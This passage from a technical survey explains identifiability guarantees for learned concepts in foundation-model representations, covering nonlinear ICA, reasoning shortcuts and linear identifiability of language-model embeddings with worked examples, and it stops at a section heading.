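# Identifiability guarantees for concepts in foundation-model representations, and whether they rule out shortcuts

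## What does it mean for a concept to be identifiable, and what is a shortcut?

A foundation model is a large neural network that a developer trains once on broad data, such as web text or captioned photographs, and other people then adapt to many tasks. For each input, the network computes a long list of numbers called a representation (also an embedding or activation). Nobody labels the entries in this list, but people would like to use them to tell, for example, whether the traffic light in a photograph is red or whether somebody is crossing the road. Properties like these that a person could name are called concepts. Theorists treat them as hidden variables because they had values when the photograph was taken and affected its pixels, but the dataset contains only the pixels.

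Whether the data determine the hidden values is the question of identifiability. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, put the requirement in its strict form. Take any two settings of a model, $\theta$ and $\theta'$. If both give the observed data $x$ the same distribution, they must be the same setting:

$$p_\theta(x) = p_{\theta'}(x) \;\Rightarrow\; \theta = \theta'.$$

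When this condition holds, a model that fits the data perfectly also has the hidden part right. Otherwise, two models can fit the data equally well but differ in the hidden part. More data from the same source will not help, because the condition already assumes that the distribution of $x$ is known exactly. In practice, according to *Beyond ICA* (Wu, 2026), training twice on the same data can produce entirely different mechanisms.

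The textbook failure needs only two variables. Suppose photographs of some object vary in brightness $z_1$ and size $z_2$, and suppose these are independent standard Gaussians (mean 0, variance 1). Rotate them by 45 degrees:

$$z_1' = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad z_2' = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}.$$

Each new variable has mean 0 and variance ½ + ½ = 1. The two are jointly Gaussian with covariance ½ − ½ = 0, so the rotated pair is again a pair of independent standard Gaussians. We can then build a second model whose decoder (the part that turns hidden values into data) undoes the rotation and then applies the first model's decoder. The two models generate the same photographs with the same frequencies.

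But the two models describe any one photograph differently. An object one unit brighter and one unit larger than average is (1, 1) in the first model and (0, 1.41) in the second. If the object gets one unit brighter, only one number changes in the first model, giving (2, 1). Both change in the second, giving (0.71, 2.12), because each of its numbers mixes brightness and size.

### The ladder of ambiguities

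Some such changes are harmless. If the second model had only listed size before brightness, or measured brightness in units half as large, it would still have recovered the concepts. Theorems therefore guarantee recovery up to a stated ambiguity. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) writes $g$ for the unknown process that turns concepts into data and $f$ for the encoder, which turns data into learned values. The encoder identifies the concepts up to a class of transformations $\mathcal G$ if $f \circ g = h$ for some $h$ in $\mathcal G$. In other words, the learned values differ from the true concepts only by a transformation in $\mathcal G$.

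Their worked example is an electrical circuit with four quantities: temperature $T$, resistance $R$, current $I$ and voltage $V$. The table uses it for every rung of the ladder. For the block-wise rung, the table applies the definition from *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) to two pairs of circuit quantities.

| What the guarantee leaves open | Possible learned values | What a user must still find out |
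|---|---|---|
| Nothing (exact recovery) | $(T, R, I, V)$ | Nothing |
| Order and scale | $(2T, -R, 0.5I, 3V)$ | Which number is which, and its unit |
| Order and a one-to-one recoding of each concept | $(\tanh T, R^3, \sqrt[3]{I}, \sinh V)$ | Which number is which, and a curve for each |
| Any invertible scrambling inside a block | $(\Psi_1(T,R), \Psi_2(I,V))$ | Which block is which, and how to unscramble it |
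| An invertible linear map of everything | $A\,(T,R,I,V)^\top$ | A direction in the whole space for each concept |

The rungs are ordered from strong to weak by how far a single learned number can be trusted to stand for a single concept. However, a weaker rung can exclude distortions that a stronger one allows. For example, the middle rung allows a recoding like $\tanh T$, but the bottom rung excludes it because it is not linear. The bottom rung is still useful because somebody with labelled examples can fit a linear classifier to recover each concept, but they can't pick one coordinate and assume it represents "current".

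Existing results reach different levels of identifiability. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) proves recovery up to order and one-to-one recoding. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a representation as a combination of a few active features. The autoencoders recovered four known concepts in sentences up to a linear transformation, but not up to order and sign.

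The circuit also shows why the phrase "true concepts" can mislead. Voltage equals current times resistance, and resistance depends on temperature, so the four quantities have only two degrees of freedom. An encoder that recovers only temperature $T$ and current $I$ therefore loses no information about the other two. Every guarantee is relative to a list of hidden variables that somebody chose. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the right level of description depends on the task and that the representation alone cannot determine it.

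### Why data alone do not suffice

When the mixing is linear, the rotation trick works only for Gaussian hidden variables. Non-Gaussian variables restore identifiability, a classical result that Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) review in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*. The resulting method is independent component analysis (ICA). For example, two independent uniform variables fill a square. Rotating them by 45 degrees turns the square into a diamond, so the rotation would be visible in the data.

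A nonlinear decoder removes this protection. Khemakhem and colleagues describe a transformation that makes each variable Gaussian, rotates the result, then reverses the first step. For two independent variables distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, the first step maps the point (0.84, 0.84) to (1, 1), a rotation of 45 degrees moves it to (0, 1.41), and the last step maps it to (0.50, 0.92). The points still fill the square evenly, but they have moved, and each new coordinate depends on both old ones. A flexible decoder can reverse all three steps and generate the same data from the new coordinates.

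Hyvärinen and Pajunen had proved more generally in 1999 that any random vector, whatever its distribution, can be transformed into independent standard Gaussian components, and that the first component can be a simple recoding of any variable in the vector. That vector can be the observed data, so, as *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) points out, any observed variable could count as an independent component. For example, the top-left pixel of a photograph could count as one of the photograph's underlying causes, which is absurd.

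Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that, for any two or more independent hidden variables with a density, infinitely many one-to-one transformations preserve the distribution while making every new variable depend on every old one. They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets, using six methods meant to give each concept its own coordinate. Random seeds and tuning settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and there was apparently no way to pick out the good models without the true labels.

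This impossibility result covers arbitrary data and arbitrary models, and Locatello and colleagues say it does not make the task hopeless in practice. It means that choosing among the candidate representations requires something besides the raw data. Khemakhem and colleagues use an extra observed variable, such as a class label or a time index, that shifts the distribution of the concepts. If the distribution varies enough and in the right way, often only the order of the concepts and a one-to-one recoding of each remain undetermined.

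Wu uses no labels, but assumes that the decoder consists of finitely many affine pieces (each a linear map plus a shift) and that the hidden variables follow a mixture of Gaussians. One of his conditions rules out the rotation trick by requiring that no affine change of coordinates except the identity maps the mixture onto itself. A single round Gaussian violates this condition because every rotation about its center maps it onto itself, while a mixture of two components generically satisfies it. Together with conditions on how the pieces meet and overlap, this determines the decoder up to one affine map. If the concepts are also independent within each component, only their order, scale and shift remain undetermined. Unsupervised nonlinear recovery is therefore possible for data of this form.

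### Agreement between models, agreement with the truth

So far "identifiable" has covered two different properties, which *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes. Statistical identifiability concerns whether retraining gives the same representation. It requires the representations of any two models that minimise the same loss on the same distribution to match, up to a transformation from an agreed group and an error of at most $\epsilon$. Structural identifiability requires the representation of every such model to match the actual hidden variables, again up to a transformation from the group and an error of at most $\epsilon$.

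Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability, since two models that both match the truth can be matched to each other. The reverse does not hold, because ten networks could learn perfectly matching representations that all mix brightness and size in the same way.

In practice, anyone with two trained models can measure the statistical property. Nelson and colleagues compared two separately trained copies of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. After the best reordering of coordinates, the average mismatch was 0.219 of the diameter of the representation space. The best rotation with rescaling reduced it to 0.150, and the best linear map to 0.131. They call this excellent linear alignment, which seems generous given that the best linear map left a mismatch of 0.036 for a pair of masked autoencoders (networks that learn by filling in hidden parts of an image). These comparisons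 don't measure whether the shared representation contains the concepts that a person had in mind. Testing that requires the true concept values, which nobody has for web-scale data.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a solution that predicts well on the training distribution without using the intended concepts or rule. The familiar case is reliance on a spurious cue. Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of a shortcut. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) finds three in the literature: a feature that gives high accuracy until the data distribution shifts, a feature whose correlation with the label is not causal, and a feature that small adversarial changes to the input can break.

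The paper's own definition compares two features on cases where they conflict. In one example, the task is to say whether a handwritten digit is at least 5, and the digits are coloured red or green in a way that happens to track the answer. A model that relies on colour separates every pair of images with the same answer but different colours, and fails to separate every pair with the same colour but different answers, so it gets the maximum shortcut bias of 1. A model that relies on the digit scores 0. Conflicting examples like these expose the shortcut, but they have to be collected first.

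A reasoning shortcut is harder to expose, because the model's rule is correct and the data may be complete. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) gives an overview of the phenomenon. It arises in systems where a concept extractor maps an input to concept values and an inference layer maps those values to a label. In a reasoning shortcut, the system predicts the right labels with a fixed, correct inference layer, but the extractor assigns the wrong concept values.

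Their main example is a car that looks at dashcam images and must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. The training data record only whether stopping was correct. Here are the four possible scenes, with what three different extractors would report:

| True scene | Correct extractor | Swapped extractor | Merged extractor | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | neither | neither | neither | go |
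| Red light only | red light | pedestrian | red light | stop |
| Pedestrian only | pedestrian | red light | red light | stop |
| Both | both | both | red light | stop |

All three cars behave identically in every scene, so even millions of flawless training examples covering all four scenes would not distinguish them. This is another form of the rotation problem, in which the symmetry comes from the "or" in the traffic rule instead of the round Gaussian.

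The error does no harm as long as the rule stays the same. Marconato and colleagues then use the extractor in an ambulance, which may cross a red light in an emergency unless there are pedestrians on the road. When there is a pedestrian and no red light, both the swapped and the merged extractor predict a red light and no pedestrian, so the ambulance drives on.

The swap only reorders the concepts, so a guarantee that leaves order open permits it, and a few labelled photographs would be enough to detect it and correct the names. The merger, however, destroys information. Marconato and colleagues note that matching learned concepts to labels after training works only if the extractor has recovered the concepts up to order and one-to-one recoding, so it cannot work once the extractor has collapsed several into one.

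In many systems the inference layer is learned too, so the failure can lie in the concepts, the inference rule or both. This is called a joint reasoning shortcut. Marconato and colleagues give an example in which a model must determine whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd. The training pairs are even–even, odd–odd and odd–even. Suppose the extractor outputs 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one, and the inference layer learns to subtract the second value from the first. The results for the training pairs are 0, 0 and 1, all correct. But for an even digit followed by an odd one, which was not in training, the model outputs −1 instead of 1.

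Learning the layer makes some errors harmless. If the car's extractor swaps its two concepts, or reports "no red light" where it should report "red light", a learned layer can compensate, and the extractor and layer together are equivalent to the intended solution after the concepts are renamed. But learning the layer also allows many new wrong combinations of extractor and layer. Every reasoning shortcut is also a joint reasoning shortcut, and there can be far more joint shortcuts than ordinary ones.

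A foundation model is not divided into an extractor and a layer, so it is unclear whether any of this theory applies to it. Marconato and colleagues suggest that pre-training may help, because a model probably has to keep elementary concepts such as colour and shape apart to match huge numbers of images with captions. But they also cite recent findings that such models can fail to identify some basic visual concepts. Theorems that might settle the matter have started to appear, including those in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*. According to the overview, it remains to be understood "how this relates to shortcuts when these guarantees are ...".

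## What does next-token prediction determine about a language model's concepts?

A language model learns by predicting text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, from training data that contain no concept labels. Yet researchers repeatedly find that a concept such as "this text is in French" corresponds to a direction in the model's representation. This is puzzling because two models could make identical predictions with different internals. For the last layer, we can work out in a few lines of algebra how much of the representation's geometry the predictions determine.

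### Equal predictions give linearly related representations

By the last layer, the model has turned the context $x$ (all the text so far) into a vector $f(x)$ of $d$ numbers. It also stores a vector $u(y)$ of the same length for every token $y$ in its vocabulary. The probability of the next token depends on the inner product of the two:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)^\top u(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(f(x)^\top u(y')\big)}.$$

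The denominator is the same for every token, so it cancels when we compare two tokens. Pick any reference token $y_0$, take logarithms and subtract:

$$\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y_0 \mid x) = f(x)^\top \big(u(y) - u(y_0)\big).$$

Now suppose a second model, with vectors $f'$ and $u'$ of the same length, predicts exactly the same probabilities. The left side is then the same for both models, so the right sides must also agree for every context and token. Choose $d$ tokens besides the reference and make their difference vectors the columns of a square matrix $D$. Do the same for the second model to get $D'$. The $d$ equations become

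$$D^\top f(x) = D'^\top f'(x), \qquad\text{so}\qquad f(x) = M f'(x) \ \text{ with } \ M = (D^\top)^{-1} D'^\top.$$

Because the matrix $M$ does not depend on $x$, the same linear map turns the second model's representation of every context into the first model's. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved this for a family of models that includes BERT, GPT-2, GPT-3 and image classifiers. They also trained a small word-embedding model twice on the same text, using two-dimensional representations so they could plot the results. The two plots looked different at first, but looked alike after the researchers fitted a linear map from one to the other.

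The map can change the angle between two representations. Suppose the tokens are "the" (the reference), "cat" and "dog", and the first model's difference vectors for "cat" and "dog" are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A context that gives "cat" a log-odds of 2 over "the", and "dog" a log-odds of 1, has the representation (2, 1). If the second model's difference vectors are (1, 1) and (0, 1), it must represent this context as (1, 1) to make the same predictions. In general, (a, b) in the first model becomes (a − b, b) in the second. Two contexts at right angles in the first model, (1, 0) and (0, 1), therefore become (1, 0) and (−1, 1), which are 135 degrees apart. So the predictions do not determine the angle between two representations, which people often use to measure similarity. However, they determine what a linear probe (a linear classifier trained on the representation) can find, because any probe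 that works on one model works on the other after multiplication by a matrix.

Inverting $D$ is the step that can fail. It requires the token differences to point in $d$ independent directions, which takes at least $d+1$ tokens. Roeder and colleagues call this a diversity condition. A language model with a few thousand dimensions and tens of thousands of tokens has enough tokens, whereas an image classifier with ten classes can satisfy the condition only if its representation has at most nine dimensions. Roeder and colleagues consider the condition mild because randomly initialised vectors are linearly dependent with probability zero, but that argument excludes only exact dependence. If the differences almost lie in a smaller subspace, the inverse of $D$ has very large entries, and models whose predictions are close but not identical can have very different representations.

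Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, drop both the diversity condition and the assumption that the two models have the same number of dimensions. Suppose every context vector has the form $(a, b, 0)$ and every token difference has the form $(c, 0, e)$. Their inner product is $ac$, so $b$ and $e$ never affect a prediction. A one-dimensional model that stores only $a$ and $c$ makes the same predictions. They call the number of dimensions that affect predictions (one in this example) the model's effective complexity. They prove that two models make the same predictions if and only if they have the same effective complexity and invertible linear maps connect the parts of their representations that affect predictions.

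Next-token predictions don't determine the rest of the representation. In the example, $b$ could record the mood of the text, the number of commas or nothing at all. This affects some well-known observations about linear structure, such as that the difference between a model's vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is often parallel to the difference between "lucky" and "luckiest". Changing $b$ for one of these four words makes the differences no longer parallel but leaves all predictions the same. Properties defined through the predictions are more robust. For example, one can append the question "Is the text written in English?" to many texts and check whether a linear boundary separates the texts after which "yes" is the most likely next token from those after which it is "no". Marconato and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, such linear properties hold either in all models with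 the same predictions or in none. Finding out which is the case requires examining one of the models.

These results concern whether models agree with each other, not whether they match the truth, because neither theorem assumes anything about the process that produced the text. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) raises this objection to Roeder and colleagues' result. A theorem about true concepts has to assume something about how concepts produce text.

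### Adding a model of where text comes from

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, make such an assumption. A list of discrete concepts $c$ (topic, language, tense and so on) takes some joint configuration, and this configuration generates both the context and the next token:

$$p(x, y) = \sum_c p(x \mid c)\, p(y \mid c)\, p(c).$$

The concepts may influence each other in any way, and different configurations may produce the same text. These assumptions are more realistic than those of earlier theories that treated text as continuous or required every concept to be recoverable from it. However, the formula implies that the context has no influence on the next token once the concepts are known. If a story introduces a character with an invented name and the next token repeats that name, the name must be one of the concepts. There must therefore be many more concepts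 than the properties a person would think to list.

The aim is to connect $f(x)$ with the posterior $p(c \mid x)$, the probability of each configuration given the context. (A posterior measures how strongly the context suggests a concept, through whatever cue is available.) By Bayes' rule, every configuration $c$ satisfies

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(c \mid x)\, p(y \mid c)}{p(c \mid x, y)}.$$

Take logarithms and average over configurations with weights $p(c \mid y)$. The left side does not depend on $c$, so averaging leaves it alone:

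$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_c p(c \mid y) \log p(c \mid x) + \sum_c p(c \mid y)\log p(y \mid c) - \sum_c p(c \mid y) \log p(c \mid x, y).$$

From here the derivation proceeds as before. Subtract the equation for the reference token, collect $d$ tokens and invert $D^\top$. This gives Liu and colleagues' main theorem:

$$f(x) = A\,\big[\log p(c_i \mid x)\big]_i + b - (D^\top)^{-1} h(x).$$

The bracket is a vector with one log-posterior for each joint configuration $c_i$ of all the concepts. The constant $b$ comes from the middle sum, which does not involve the context. The matrix is $A = (D^\top)^{-1} Q$, where the entry of $Q$ for token $y_j$ and configuration $c_i$ is $p(c_i \mid y_j) - p(c_i \mid y_0)$. The last term is a remainder, with $h$ built from the third sum. If this remainder vanishes, the representation is a linear function of the log-posteriors.

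Liu and colleagues use four conditions to get there:

- **Diversity.** The token differences span the space, as in Roeder and colleagues' proof. Otherwise $D$ has no inverse, and part of $f(x)$ has nothing to do with predictions, let alone concepts.
- **Near-invertibility.** The context and next token together almost settle the concepts: the likeliest configuration has probability $1-\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ close to 0. Irony that leaves no trace in the text would violate this.
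- **Total variation.** Knowing only that the next token is $y_j$ instead of $y_0$ hardly changes the probabilities of the configurations. The total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute changes) must shrink faster than $1/|\log \epsilon|$. Otherwise the remainder can grow as $\epsilon$ falls, because it contains logarithms of very small probabilities.
- **Coverage.** For every configuration, $\log p(c \mid x, y_j)$ and $\log p(c \mid x, y_0)$ differ by at most a small number $\delta$. This bounds the part of the remainder that total variation does not control.

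A small example shows what these conditions do. Suppose the only concept is whether the text is English or French, both languages are equally common, and the only tokens are "le" and "the". The next token is "le" with probability 0.9 in French text and 0.1 in English text. The representation needs only one number, which can be the log-odds of "le" over "the", and the constant $b$ is zero. The table compares these log-odds with the concept term $A[\log p(c_i \mid x)]_i$, first for this strong link between language and token, and then for a weak one, with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45.

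| Probability of French, given the context | Strong cue: concept term | Strong cue: actual log-odds | Weak cue: concept term | Weak cue: actual log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 1.76 | 1.52 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| 99% | 3.68 | 2.11 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| 99.9% | 5.53 | 2.19 | 0.69 | 0.20 |

The concept term keeps growing, but the actual log-odds level off because even a context that is certainly French gives "le" a probability of only 0.9. The remainder is the gap between the two, and at 99.9% it is 3.34 for the strong cue. The weak cue comes closer to satisfying the total variation condition and reduces the gap to 0.49. But it also reduces the log-odds from 2.19 to 0.20, so the error is larger relative to the log-odds the formula should explain.

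The coverage condition has the same effect in general. By Bayes' rule, the difference it bounds equals the log-odds of the two tokens given $c$, minus their log-odds given $x$. If this difference is at most $\delta$ for every configuration and context, any two contexts must give the tokens the same log-odds to within $2\delta$. With $\delta = 0.1$, switching from an English context to a French one could multiply the odds of "le" against "the" by at most 1.22. Liu and colleagues say the condition applies to the configurations relevant to the text, but their proof uses it for all of them. As $\delta$ approaches zero, the remainder vanishes, but so do the differences between contexts that the representation was supposed to encode.

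The paper also states the formula without a remainder for $\epsilon = 0$. All configurations except one then have probability zero given the context and the token, so the logarithms of those probabilities are infinite. The proof keeps only the configuration with nonzero probability, although the average runs over every configuration compatible with the token. The equation with its remainder therefore holds whenever the probabilities are positive, but the theorem does not establish that the concept term dominates. Experiments are needed to test whether real models come close to this.

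### A million configurations in a few thousand dimensions

Even if the remainder were zero, the representation would not contain every log-posterior. The matrix $A$ has one column for each joint configuration and one row for each dimension of the representation. With 20 binary concepts and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, that makes $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 columns and 4,096 rows. $A$ therefore has no inverse, and at least 1,044,480 independent changes to the vector of log-posteriors leave $f(x)$ unchanged.

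The same limit follows without the approximation. Under the diversity condition, $f(x)$ and the next-token probabilities determine each other, so the representation contains only the information about the concepts that the token probabilities contain. Those probabilities are averages over the concept values, $p(y \mid x) = \sum_c p(y \mid c)\, p(c \mid x)$. In the example of the car that must stop for a red light or a pedestrian, every description of a road scene in the training text might end in "stop" or "go". The three scenes that call for stopping (a red light, a pedestrian, or both) then give "stop" the same probability, so the representation determines only how likely it is that the road is clear. It need not distinguish the light from the pedestrian. If the descriptions sometimes continue with "because the light was red", the token probabilities differ between the scenes, and the representation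 can distinguish the two concepts.

Liu and colleagues recover something useful by asking for less. Suppose the context almost settles the concepts. They argue that the joint posterior is then close to a product of separate posteriors, one for each concept. The million log-posteriors become sums of 20 pairs of numbers, which fit easily into 4,096 dimensions. Two corollaries follow:

- If two inputs differ in a single concept, the difference between their representations depends only on the change in that concept's log-posterior. For a binary concept, all such differences lie along one direction. This would explain why "man" minus "woman" is close to "king" minus "queen", and why adding a concept's direction to a representation (steering) can change the output.
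- A linear classifier can separate the two inputs, and its weights match the concept's direction: they give about 1 for the concept itself.

The formula for $A$ also shows where a concept's direction comes from. For each token, the sum of the entries of $Q$ over all configurations in which the concept has a given value measures how much more that token is associated with the value than the reference token is. A concept has no direction if all tokens are equally associated with it. Two concepts whose associations vary together across the vocabulary share a direction, so no linear probe on the last layer can tell them apart.

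Two inputs can seem minimally different to a person and still not meet the corollaries' requirements. Suppose that neither of two sentences is about sport, but the model gives sport a probability of one in ten thousand for one sentence and one in a hundred million for the other. A person wouldn't notice the difference, but the log-posteriors differ by 9.2. The proof treats such differences as negligible because the probabilities are tiny, but a tiny difference between probabilities can be a large difference between their logarithms.

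### Tests on simulated data and on real models

Liu and colleagues ran simulations in which they knew the true concepts. They drew binary concepts from random causal graphs, converted them into binary observations, hid one observation and trained a small network to predict it from the others. Then they checked whether a linear classifier could read the concepts from the network's last layer. With three concepts, accuracy rose as they added observations, as the theory predicts, because more observations make the concepts easier to infer. With four to eight concepts, accuracy stayed high for both sparse and dense graphs. But eight binary concepts have only 256 configurations, and the network had 256 units per layer, so the simulations did not test the case that applies to language models, where configurations vastly outnumber dimensions.

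Nobody has a list of the true concepts for real models, so Liu and colleagues tested the second corollary instead. They took 27 binary concepts from earlier work, each with between 4 and 228 pairs of words that differ in the concept, such as "accept" and "accepts", "actor" and "actress", "album" and "albums", or "April" and "avril". For each concept, they computed the average difference between the representations of the paired words and separately trained a linear classifier to tell the two sides of the pairs apart. They scaled all vectors to the same length and took the dot product of every average difference with every classifier's weights. If the corollary holds, the 27-by-27 table of results should be close to the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

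They report this pattern in the Pythia, Llama 2, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. Because the same word pairs had supplied both the differences and the classifiers, they repeated the test using half the pairs for the differences and the other half for the classifiers, on Pythia models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion. The diagonal remained high across random splits, and well above the result for classifiers trained on shuffled labels. Eight further contrasts on Pythia, including "good" against "bad" and "authentic" against "fake", gave a similar pattern.

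This is good evidence that the 27 concepts have consistent linear directions, but weaker evidence for the theorem, because other explanations predict much the same table. If a classifier separates two round clouds of points, its weights run parallel to the difference between their centers, whatever produced the clouds. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine of about 1/64, so unrelated directions would also give near-zero entries off the diagonal.

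An exact identity matrix is impossible for this list. Six of the concepts are changes between the same four verb forms. The step from "adding" to "adds" equals the step from "add" to "adds" minus the step from "add" to "adding". A classifier that gives 1 for "add" to "adds" and 0 for "add" to "adding" must therefore give 1 − 0 = 1 for "adding" to "adds", where the identity matrix has a zero. Scaling the vectors changes the size of this entry but cannot make it zero. The four translation concepts among French, German, Spanish and English overlap in a similar way. So although each of the 27 directions is a good direction, together they do not represent 27 separate hidden variables.

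Liu and colleagues also tried to measure the theorem's conditions. They turned the outputs of the 27 classifiers into one set of probabilities summing to 1, which treats the concepts as mutually exclusive even though a word can be both French and plural. The total variation distances from a reference concept ranged from 0.075 to 0.294. Their stand-in for $\epsilon$ was 0.747, taken from the end of the distribution where the probabilities were most concentrated. Multiplying each distance by $|\log 0.747| = 0.29$ gave at most 0.086, which they take as a sign that the remainder is negligible. But this logarithm is small only because $\epsilon$ is large, and the theorem needs $\epsilon$ close to zero. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, the same largest distance would give 2.03.

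Liu and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from classifiers that reached high accuracy on held-out word pairs for most concepts. But high accuracy requires only that the two groups fall on opposite sides of a boundary, which can happen even when the remainder is large. The classifiers still have practical value, and Liu and colleagues also use them as a benchmark for sparse autoencoders. They hope that others will find ways to separate a representation into the posteriors of single concepts.

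### Earlier layers, within a tolerance

The results so far apply to the last layer, where representations enter the predictions through an inner product. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, since experiments often find concepts as linear structures in the middle layers, and some of these structures fade or change before the output. Nelson and colleagues extend the theory to middle layers by giving up exact agreement.

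Split a network into an early part $f$, which produces the middle-layer representation, and a late part $r$, which turns it into the output. Assume that retraining always gives the same output. Assume also that $r$ is smooth, that it never maps two representations to the same output, and that it changes the distance between nearby points by a factor of at most $1+L$ in either direction. Finally, assume that the representations fill a convex region with diameter $\Delta$. Then the middle layers of two trained networks match after a rotation, reflection or shift, with an error of at most

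$$\epsilon = c\,\sqrt{2L + L^2}\;\Delta,$$

where $c$ depends only on the number of dimensions. (This $\epsilon$ is a tolerance on the distance between representations and has nothing to do with Liu and colleagues' $\epsilon$.)

The proof maps the first network's middle layer to the second's by applying the first network's late part to reach the shared output, then running the second network's late part backwards. Each step distorts distances by a factor of at most $1+L$, so the combined map distorts them by at most $(1+L)^2$. A known result in geometry is that a map that nearly preserves distances is close to one that preserves them exactly, and on a convex region the only exact ones are combinations of rotations, reflections and shifts. This guarantee is stronger than the one at the last layer, where the representation is determined only up to a linear map, which can also stretch one direction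 relative to another.

The bound is very loose. In three dimensions $c$ is about 18.8, and it does not get smaller in higher dimensions. If the late layers distort distances by 1%, the bound permits an error of 2.7 times the diameter of the whole representation, which excludes nothing. To guarantee an error of at most 10% of the diameter, the distortion would have to stay below about 0.0014%. The theorem is more useful for its prediction that two networks agree more closely when they distort distances less. Nelson and colleagues tested this by training pairs of small autoencoders (networks that compress an input and reconstruct it) on handwritten digits, with a setting that controls how much the decoder distorts distances. Less distortion did lead to closer agreement, even when the reconstructions were poor.

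A further difficulty for language models is the assumption that the late layers never merge two representations, which means everything in the middle layer must survive until the output. A model violates this assumption if it computes the mood of a passage in a middle layer and then discards it because the next token doesn't depend on it. Such discarded concepts are a large part of why people study middle layers.

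The other difficulty is that the proof requires both networks to have the same output, and for language models Nelson and colleagues use the representation just before the token probabilities as the output. Predictions fix this representation only up to a linear map, which can stretch distances by any amount, as the map in the cat-and-dog example does. The rotation result therefore follows only if this linear map is also nearly a rotation. One could instead use the log-odds of all tokens as the output, since equal predictions fix them exactly, but then the token vectors would also have to preserve distances.

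The experiments do not settle the question, because the comparison of two Pythia models used only the layer before the output. A comparison of two masked autoencoders tests the theorem more directly. The best rotation with rescaling left an average mismatch of 0.109 of the diameter, about three times the mismatch left by the best linear map. The two networks' representations therefore matched quite well, but a fair part of the difference was stretching, which the theorem would rule out only if distortion were very small.

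### Recovering true factors, and the microscopy result

A rotation still mixes the coordinates. Nelson and colleagues remove it with independent component analysis (ICA). They first whiten the representation, rescaling it so that its coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, then search for the rotation that makes the coordinates as non-Gaussian as possible. They prove that if ICA converges to a well-defined solution in both networks, small mismatches remain small, and only the order and signs of the coordinates are left undetermined. In practice, ICA closed 59% of the gap between the best reordering and the best rotation for the masked autoencoders, but only 25% for Pythia.

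Guaranteeing recovery of the true hidden variables requires further assumptions. The variables must be independent and non-Gaussian, the process that turns them into data must itself nearly preserve distances, and the network must reconstruct its input perfectly. A white square sliding across a black image satisfies the distance condition, since every small step flips the same number of pixels. On four image datasets with known factors, ICA raised the average score for how well each coordinate isolates one factor from 0.39 to 0.65, compared with 0.59 for the best specialised method. The experimenters used the true factors to choose settings for all methods, which gave each an advantage. A next-token predictor does not reconstruct its input, so the guarantee does not apply to language models.

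The largest application is in biology. Laboratories alter a gene in cells, stain the cells and photograph them, but the images also vary with the microscope and the day's preparation. Nelson and colleagues took OpenPhenom, a masked autoencoder trained on such images, and applied ICA to its representations without specifying which variation was technical. They then trained a classifier to distinguish altered cells from untreated ones and tested it on plates left out of its training. The scores below give the probability that the classifier ranks a random altered sample above a random untreated one, so guessing would score 0.5.

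| Altered gene | Original representation | Whitened | Whitened, random rotation | Whitened, ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CYP11B1 | 0.663 | 0.692 | 0.678 | 0.709 |
| EIF3H | 0.682 | 0.724 | 0.725 | 0.749 |
| HCK | 0.670 | 0.693 | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| MTOR | 0.663 | 0.690 | 0.679 | 0.705 |
| PLK1 | 0.803 | 0.811 | 0.792 | 0.815 |
| SRC | 0.660 | 0.694 | 0.676 | 0.706 |

ICA gave the best score for all six genes, although whitening alone accounts for more than half of each improvement. The comparison with a random rotation is the most informative because both versions contain exactly the same information. The classifier still does better with ICA because it consists of decision trees, which split on one coordinate at a time and so benefit when a coordinate represents one thing. ICA also concentrated the useful information. The most important quarter of the coordinates scored 39% higher than the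 rest after ICA, compared with 16% in the original representation. Nelson and colleagues conclude that ICA separates biological from technical variation. Better scores on unseen plates support this, but nobody has measured the true biological factors in these images, so the experiment can't show that any single coordinate corresponds to one of them.

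## Can chosen concepts be recovered by comparing filtered datasets?

The guarantees for next-token prediction leave at least a linear map undetermined, and they cover whatever concepts affect the text. A researcher usually has a few particular concepts in mind and can filter data for them, for example by selecting photographs of red objects from a large collection. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) asked in *Learning Interpretable Concepts* when such filtered datasets are enough to recover the chosen concepts. They published another version at the NeurIPS conference as *From Causal to Concept-Based Representation Learning*.

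They started from a practical problem in causal representation learning, which tries to recover all the hidden variables behind the data. Most of the field's guarantees require roughly one dataset per hidden variable, collected after an experimenter has intervened on that variable. This is infeasible for photographs, which may have thousands of hidden variables, most of them uninteresting.

### Concepts as directions, datasets as noisy filters

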